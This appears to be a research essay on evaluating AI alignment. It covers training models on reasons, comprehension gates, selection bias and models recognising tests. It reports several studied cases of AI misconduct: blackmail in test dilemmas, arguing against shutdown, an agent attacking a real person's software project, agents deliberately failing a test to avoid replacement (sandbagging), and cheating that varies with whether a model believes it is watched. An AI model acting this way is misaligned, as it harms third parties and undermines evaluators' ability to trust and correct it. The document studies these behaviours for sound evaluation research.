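If teaching a model reasons made its conduct more reliable, even people who care only about conduct would have cause to want them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide some of the best evidence on this, from training experiments at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions in three tests built around fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers trained it further on several kinds of example, with these results on the same tests:

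| Further training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The model in the training examples behaved well with or without ethical reasoning in its responses, so the actions alone cannot explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The advice achieved the same result as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act.

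Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test result but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. An evaluator who saw only the test would have rated both models equally. Once developers have trained a model on cases like the test, it will probably behave well on the test however it behaves elsewhere, so good behaviour on the test is much weaker evidence of alignment.

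The audits do not show that reasons alone made the difference, because they included the model trained on the larger set of test-like dilemmas, whose responses also contained ethical reasoning. The advice also differed by putting the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize that varied training data matters too, and acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives the user, so the experiments do not establish that the model acts for those reasons.

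De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on something much simpler. They trained a small model on maths answers with a box around the final result, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding text, whatever its content. The sentence given as a "reason" also only stated a policy and did not explain why boxes are useful.

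In another experiment, training a model to give more explicit reasons for its own continued operation made it argue more strongly against shutdown in new scenarios. Training on reasons can therefore make unwanted behaviour generalise too.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a less favourable result for giving models reasons for their rules. Grounding rules in values is evidently not enough to make a model behave well. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, a model with rules grounded in values gave subtly misaligned answers 40.5% of the time. The figure was 32.5% for a model with bare rules and 1.0% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model used for comparison.

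These experiments support the limited claim that training on explanations often helps a behaviour carry over to new situations. They give evaluators a practical reason to consider more than a model's actions, but they don't show that a good explanation proves the model is reliable.

### Three cases

Judging alignment by conduct, intent, reasons or reliability leads to different judgements. The table applies each standard to three cases: a model that cooperates by default while misreading the payoffs, a model that cooperates because of a meaningless score, and an agent that follows a safety rule it cannot state.

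| What matters | Misread payoffs | Meaningless score | Unstated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Good with a partner that reciprocates | Good if the partner also cooperates | Good |
| Intent | Unclear | Possibly well-meaning but mistaken | Unclear |
| Right reasons | Absent | Absent | Present if the agent responds to the facts behind the rule |
| Reliability | Doubtful if the payoffs change | Poor, since false scores also work | Unknown until tested on new cases |

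If the model misread the payoffs, calling it misaligned would be as unjustified as calling it aligned. It might respect its partner's interests in a game it understood.

The case of the meaningless score comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma with another AI agent. Eight of them defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a score for how similar the two players were. Six of the nine went from always defecting when the score was 0% to always cooperating when it was 100%.

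A model can defend cooperating at high scores if it treats the score as the probability p that its partner will make the same choice. With the payoffs from the invented game, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Even if the reasoning is valid, it applies only when the score contains information about how the partner decides.

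Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models where the score came from. Two of the ten sources were die rolls and coin tosses, which have nothing to do with a player's decisions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when these random scores were high, even though the prompt encouraged models to consider whether the source was relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognized the random scores as noise, but at a score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so we can't tell from its play whether it recognized the noise.

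If Gemini cooperates even on a random score, its cooperation on a relevant score is little evidence that it judged the score relevant. The cooperation was also not clearly benevolent, since the models' written reasoning in the games with an unexplained score regularly mentioned their own payoff and seldom the players' joint welfare. On Christiano's definition, a model that was mistaken about the score could still count as aligned with its user if it was trying to earn points for that user.

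The mistake could still cause harm. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use a fabricated score to manipulate an agent, for example to make it cooperate with a partner that plans to defect. People have a similar weakness. Earlier research found that they were more helpful towards strangers who shared their birthday.

An agent might never break an unstated rule against emailing customer records outside the company, yet tell an evaluator that no rule restricts such emails. On Kierans and colleagues' view of moral reasoning, the agent has not shown that it can apply the rule, because it cannot justify its decision. Arpaly's account judges the agent more favourably, provided that it responds to what makes the emails harmful. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage from Anthropic's constitution that similarly prioritizes Claude's ability to act ethically in a specific situation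 over its ethical theorizing.

The evaluator can test the agent by changing the recipient and the attachment. If the agent refuses to send records to unfamiliar outside addresses but sends them to colleagues, and sends harmless files to both, its actions depend on the right facts. Its wrong answer then means that it failed to report the rule it follows, and its behaviour is some evidence of alignment. If it refuses to send any attachment to anyone, it is probably following a default that happens to protect customers.

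An agent that passes this test is still harder to supervise than one that can state its rule. Its operators cannot rely on the agent to tell them which emails it will refuse to send, and they may not notice if later training removes the restriction.

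## Making conclusions about values depend on task understanding

An evaluator can decide in advance to count a result as evidence about a model's propensities only if the model showed that it understood the task. Such a rule is a comprehension gate, and its coverage is the share of runs or cases that pass. Economists routinely quiz people on the instructions before an experiment, but few researchers have done the same with language models. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments that gave models economic tasks, and nearly all lacked such questions. They suspect the tasks seemed too simple to need any.

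### An early procedure

Fontana and colleagues were an early exception. The table gives examples of their questions on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rules | What is the lowest payoff a player can get in a single round? |
| History | What did player A do in round 5, and how many points did A get? |
| Score | How often has player B defected, and what is B's total? |

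The researchers had the models play against an opponent that moved at random, and asked them the questions in every round. Then they rewrote the prompt until Llama2 answered well. An early version listed past moves without the players' totals, so Llama2 had to add up the points itself and often got them wrong. Adding the totals made its answers about the score nearly perfect. With the final prompt, Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

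This procedure makes it unlikely that a model played as it did because it generally misunderstood the prompt. But the accuracy is an average, and the researchers do not report checking whether a model had the facts right when it made a particular move. Suppose a move depends on three facts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It will have all three right for only 73% of its moves, and the other 27% will count equally towards its cooperation rate. The questions also left out what the partner would do after a defection, so correct answers would not establish that a model knew enough to decide when to cooperate.

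Fontana and colleagues also used behaviour to choose how much game history to give Llama2. They reasoned that defecting is the only logical strategy against a partner that always defects, so they looked for the history length that led Llama2 to keep defecting, and settled on the last ten rounds. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can use its history, but it also means that the published cooperation rates describe Llama2 in a set-up chosen partly because it produced sensible play.

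### Four designs

Fontana and colleagues screened a prompt, but others have used similar questions to screen models. *Indirect tipping* (2026) did so before a naming game, in which players try to settle on the same symbol. The researchers generated 100 agents with random game histories and asked each one every possible question. All the models did well. Many of the wrong answers came from confusing the two players or counting both players' uses of a symbol when the question was about only one.

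*Humans Are More Diverse* interprets a model's behaviour only after three checks. The researchers first check that the game software applies the rules correctly. They then test the model with 41 questions and see whether its choices stay the same when the wording changes but the game doesn't. An evaluator who demanded a perfect score on the 41 questions would reject many capable models. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get them all right only 29% of the time if its errors were independent.

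Researchers screen single runs less often, and mostly for format. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the software substitutes a default action when it cannot read a model's reply. One such reply marks the whole game as contaminated, because the substitution affects every later round. Wang, Yao and colleagues discarded unusable answers and kept asking until they had 25 usable ones. The paired test by Li and colleagues comes closer to screening single decisions for understanding. It measured how often a model acted correctly when it had every probed fact right, and the same calculation would work for values such as cooperation or caution. PhoneSafety's conditional safe rate also screens individual moments, but it excludes useless actions rather than failed probes.

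An evaluator can also try to clarify the task and test the model again, as the DeepMind team did with its shutdown instructions. If the behaviour changes, confusion may have caused the original behaviour. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated strategy games, tested whether unclear rulebooks had affected its results. Across twelve games, the only clarification that changed any model's decisions was a sentence about an auction, which altered one model's bids. The researchers then replayed 542 matches from the 34 games whose rulebooks they had revised. Results changed significantly for one of seven pairings between models, possibly because the models had changed since the original tournament.

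Behaviour can also stay the same after a much more serious misunderstanding is corrected. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the moment before the attack in a simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the person was real and unconnected to the test. Some copies of the model continued the task, and others answered questions about it.

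After about four edits on average, most copies of Mythos 5 answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The copies that continued the task kept attacking in every sample, even after sixteen edits, so getting the facts right was evidently not enough to stop the model. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, 3 of 25 copies still went ahead.

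The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the prompt | Finding instructions that confuse models | A good average can hide many misunderstood decisions |
| Screen the model | Choosing which models to test | A model that usually understands may not have understood a given run |
| Screen the run | Linking each action to the facts behind it | The remaining runs may be unlike those removed |
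| Repair and measure again | Testing whether confusion caused the behaviour | The clarification may hint at the desired action |

Repair is the most informative design when an evaluator wants to know what a model would do if it understood, because it measures that directly. The clarification may also hint at which action to take, so the evaluator can test it in situations the model already understood. If the model's behaviour changes there too, the clarification does more than correct a mistake. For example, telling a player that mutual cooperation gives the largest total might encourage cooperation as well as inform. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, supplying verified arithmetic raised accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%, but such help could similarly influence later actions.

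### When to ask

Asking a probe question before a decision can change the decision. *Humans Are More Diverse* cites earlier experiments in which models coordinated better and scored higher if they had to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. An evaluator who used that prediction as a probe would be measuring a model that the probe had helped. But if the evaluator asks after the decision, the decision may shape the answer. A model that has just defected might describe the payoffs in a way that justifies defecting.

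Researchers who experiment on people face the same difficulty. If they measure a characteristic before a treatment, the measurement can alter how people react to the treatment. If they measure it afterwards, the treatment may already have altered the characteristic. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice. Some effects of asking people an earlier question last for weeks.

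With a language model, the evaluator can avoid both problems by asking separate copies the questions at the moment of decision. However, outputs vary between runs, so a correct answer from one copy is weak evidence about what the acting copy understands. If nine out of ten copies answer correctly, the evaluator can reasonably assume that the model usually understands the situation.

During a long task, evaluators need to ask the model at several points how it understands the task. In the incident Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 later mostly stopped acknowledging possible effects on real systems, which a single early check would have missed.

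The wording of the question also affects which models pass. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued the attack under conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An evaluator should therefore decide which questions to ask, when to ask them and what counts as a pass before looking at behaviour, because it is easy to keep adjusting these choices until the result looks right.

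### A worked example

Suppose a model plays 1,000 games. It understands the payoffs in 400 of them and cooperates in half of those. It doesn't understand the payoffs in the other 600, and cooperates in 90% of those out of habit. The evaluator can't tell which games the model understands, and so uses a probe that the model passes in 90% of the games it understands and 20% of the games it doesn't. Assume that within each group, the model is equally likely to pass whether or not it cooperates.

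| | Games | Cooperated | Passed the probe | Passed and cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 400 | 200 | 360 | 180 |
| Not understood | 600 | 540 | 120 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 480 | 288 |

The raw cooperation rate is 74%. Among the games that pass the gate, it is 60% (288 out of 480), with coverage of 48%. This is closer to the 50% rate for informed play, but it is still too high because a quarter of the games that passed are false passes, and habitual cooperation in those games raises the rate.

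A second probe with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first probe's. About 348 games would pass both, with a cooperation rate of about 53%. But coverage would fall to 35%, and 76 games that the model did understand would now fail. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because the second probe may miss the same misunderstandings as the first.

Even a perfect gate leaves a larger question open. It would find the 400 understood games and a cooperation rate of 50%, but it could not show what the model would have done in the other 600 if it had understood them. If it would have defected in all of them, the rate over all 1,000 games would have been 20%. If it would have cooperated in all of them, the rate would have been 80%. Write q for the share of games understood and p for the cooperation rate within that share. The possible range is

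from qp to qp + (1 − q).

The range is 1 − q wide, which is 60 percentage points here. If the model had understood 95% of the games, the range would be only 5 points wide. A gate is therefore much more useful for confirming that a mostly competent model understood its task than for drawing conclusions from a test that the model misunderstood most of the time.

The evaluator may be wrong to assume that the model, once it understood the 600 games, would behave in them as it does in the games it already understands. The 600 games might have longer histories or more hostile partners, and either could affect cooperation even if the model understood every game.

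### The selection problem

Dropping failed runs can also bias a comparison between two conditions, such as two prompts. Political scientists know this problem well from experiments on people. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) imagine a school that assigns students at random to a civics class and later compares how many vote. Researchers compare only the students with little interest in politics, but they measure interest after the class. Those still uninterested after taking the class are the hardest to engage, while the uninterested students who didn't take it include many whom it would have interested. The class may then appear to reduce voting even if it increased it.

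Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but selecting students by something the class could change made them different again. Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. They found that researchers had selected or adjusted data in ways that risked this bias in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals.

A comprehension gate can do the same. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of three prompts makes an agent most cautious, and tries each on 500 office tasks and 500 household tasks. With every prompt, the agent is cautious in 40% of office tasks and 80% of household tasks. The prompts differ only in which tasks they lead the agent to misunderstand.

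| Prompt | Tasks the agent understands | Raw rate of caution | Gated rate of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 60% | 60% |
| B | Office only | 60% | 40% |
| C | Household only | 60% | 80% |

An evaluator who looked only at gated rates would conclude that prompt C makes the agent twice as cautious as prompt B, although the choice of prompt makes no difference. Comparing failure rates would not reveal the mistake, because they are the same for both prompts.

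Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that equal failure rates across conditions do not justify dropping people, because different kinds of people may fail in each condition. They identified 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people after such checks. They also repeated one of these studies, a survey on American attitudes to using nuclear weapons, without dropping anyone. The original conclusion became stronger, so removing inattentive people does not always make an effect clearer.

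Aronow and colleagues calculate how much can still be known about people who would pass under every condition. With two conditions, let f be the failure rate in the second divided by the pass rate in the first. At most a fraction f of the people who passed in the first would have failed in the second. If 10% fail in each condition, f is one ninth. If 60% of those who passed in the first acted cautiously, the cautious share of people who would pass in both is between 55% and 67.5%. For prompts B and C, f is 1, so that share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

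A check is safe for this purpose if the treatment cannot affect its result. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model treats human and AI partners differently could test whether the model understands the payoffs before mentioning the partner. One copy of the model could answer these questions and another could play the game, so that the questions do not influence play.

Evaluators can also run each task under every prompt with fresh copies of the model, which is seldom practical with people. They can then compare only the tasks that the model reliably understands under every prompt. With prompts B and C, no task would qualify, so the evaluator would at least know that the gated rates are not comparable. When some tasks do qualify, the comparison is fair for those tasks but may not hold for the rest.

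### Modelling capability and propensity together

Instead of discarding runs, an evaluator can include ability in a statistical model of behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from a standard formula in educational testing, which gives the chance of success on a question of difficulty b for someone with ability θ:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number a sets how sharply success depends on ability. Because too much of a propensity can hurt as well as too little, they give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and let θ stand for the strength of the propensity:

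P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)),

with r = (u − l)/2, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

The adjustments make the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the range and about one half at each limit. One question offers a choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, and its limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, a model at −1 would always choose the best option, a model at 1 would do so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

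The formula can describe either a capability or a propensity, but not both in one equation. To combine them, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a separate program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The program used 18 ratings of the abilities the question demands, with or without ratings of the propensities it calls for. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions that often had no answer in the text, adding the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average score by less than 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding several propensities raised the score by 0.019 for a benchmark the program had not seen, and by almost nothing for familiar ones.

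These gains are small, and they concern predicting correct answers rather than identifying values. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and altruism. The paper states the assumption that success depends only on the propensity if capabilities and other propensities are irrelevant to the question. That assumption fails when a model misreads the question. The limits are also uncertain. When a language model rated the new questions without seeing the intended limits, its range matched them exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level of them for 83.2%.

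A simpler joint model suits the 1,000 games. If the model passes the probe in a share s of the games it understands and a share t of those it doesn't, coverage c determines the share understood:

q = (c − t)/(s − t) = (0.48 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40.

The evaluator can then work out the cooperation rate in each group. If x is the rate for understood games and y is the rate for the others, then 360x + 120y = 288 among the games that passed, and 40x + 480y = 452 among those that failed. The solution is x = 50% and y = 90%, which are the true values. Unlike the gate, this method uses all 1,000 games and corrects for the probe's mistakes.

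But the evaluator has to know the error rates. Someone who believed the false-pass rate was 10% instead of 20% would estimate informed cooperation at 56%. Estimating these rates requires situations where the evaluator already knows whether the model understood, and these are hard to find. The calculation also assumes that passing is unrelated to cooperating within each group. Even if the rates are correct and this assumption holds, the calculation does not show how the model would have played the misunderstood games if it had understood them.

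### What a gate should not excuse

Companies do not quiz their agents before every action, so people who use a deployed system also encounter its confused behaviour. If the model in the example is confused about as often in use as it was in the test, 74% is a better prediction of how often it will cooperate than 60%. The gated rate measures what the model tends to do when it understands the task. An evaluator needs that figure to judge whether good behaviour will last if the task changes or the model's understanding improves.

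Gates may also discard the most harmful runs. Suppose a model causes serious damage in 10 of 1,000 runs, and 480 runs pass the probe, including only one of the harmful ones. The rate of serious damage is 1% across all runs but only about 0.2% among those that pass. Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests this concern is realistic, since they found that wrong actions after a misreading were more serious in some environments. Excluding every run in which Mythos 5 misdescribed its target as simulated would have removed the attack from the results, although the model also attacked when it had strong evidence that the person was real.

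Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A gate based on task understanding should therefore limit what evaluators conclude about a model's aims from its good or bad behaviour, but evaluators should keep harmful runs in the record. If a model behaves harmfully and fails the probe of its understanding, they should investigate further, using repaired instructions or separate copies.

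A model might also feign confusion. If failing a probe always excused a bad action, a model hiding its motives would have a reason to fail on purpose. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues questioned did not do this, since they readily answered that the attack would cause harm. But some agents in SURVAIVAL deliberately failed a knowledge test to avoid being replaced.

An evaluator can make feigned misunderstanding less useful by reporting harmful runs whether or not the model passes the comprehension questions. The evaluator should also ask the same questions of copies that have not yet acted and don't know how the answers will count. If those copies usually know a fact that the acting model denies knowing after it causes harm, the denial is suspicious. It doesn't prove deceit, because the acting model may have lost track of the fact during a long task.

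### When a model recognizes the test

A model that understands a situation well may also recognize it as a test and behave differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the attack because it recognized the simulation too often to trust the result. They also suspect that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it considered that someone might be testing its alignment.

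The effect on behaviour can be large. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, on Claude models given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

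If the runs with the best understanding are also those in which the model recognizes the test, a stricter comprehension gate will select behaviour that is less typical of ordinary use. Some probes, such as "Will this harm a real person?", would select for recognition directly, because the correct answer in a simulated environment is no. It is better to ask what would follow if the scenario were real, or to ask about a fact inside it, such as which account a payment would come from.

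Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test creates the same selection problem as removing failed probes, and it can miss runs in which the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Evaluators should instead record recognition separately and measure its effect by adding or removing signs of a test. Developers do not always do this. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity linked the belief that a situation was a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2. But the company gave little or no indication of whether that belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

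### What to report

No single figure answers all of these objections, so an evaluator should report five things. The table fills them in for the 1,000 games.

| Report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | Cooperated in 740 of 1,000 games, 74% |
| Gated rate | Cooperated in 288 of the 480 games that passed, 60% |
| Coverage | 480 of 1,000 games, 48% |
| Behaviour of those that failed | Cooperated in 452 of 520 games, 87% |
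| Probes | The exact questions, the answer key, the pass mark, when the evaluator asked and which copy answered |

The model's behaviour in failed runs is a useful warning here, though it is easy to leave out. The model cooperated much more often when it failed the probe than when it passed, which suggests that much of its cooperation did not depend on the payoffs. If the two rates had been the same, the gate would not have changed the cooperation rate, though coverage would still limit what the evaluator could conclude. Simpler problems often go unreported too. Of the twelve experiments that Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed, only four reported what share of the models' answers was unusable.

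Publishing the probes lets others check for faulty questions, decide whether the set covers the decision, and rescore the runs with a different pass mark. Evaluators who have estimated the rates of false passes and false failures should publish those rates too.

An evaluator could fairly report from the table that the model cooperated in 74% of games, failed a question about the payoffs in about half of them, and cooperated less often when it passed. To conclude that the model is cooperative by disposition, the evaluator would need better evidence, such as results from a version of the game that the model understands nearly every time and in which a selfish player would defect.
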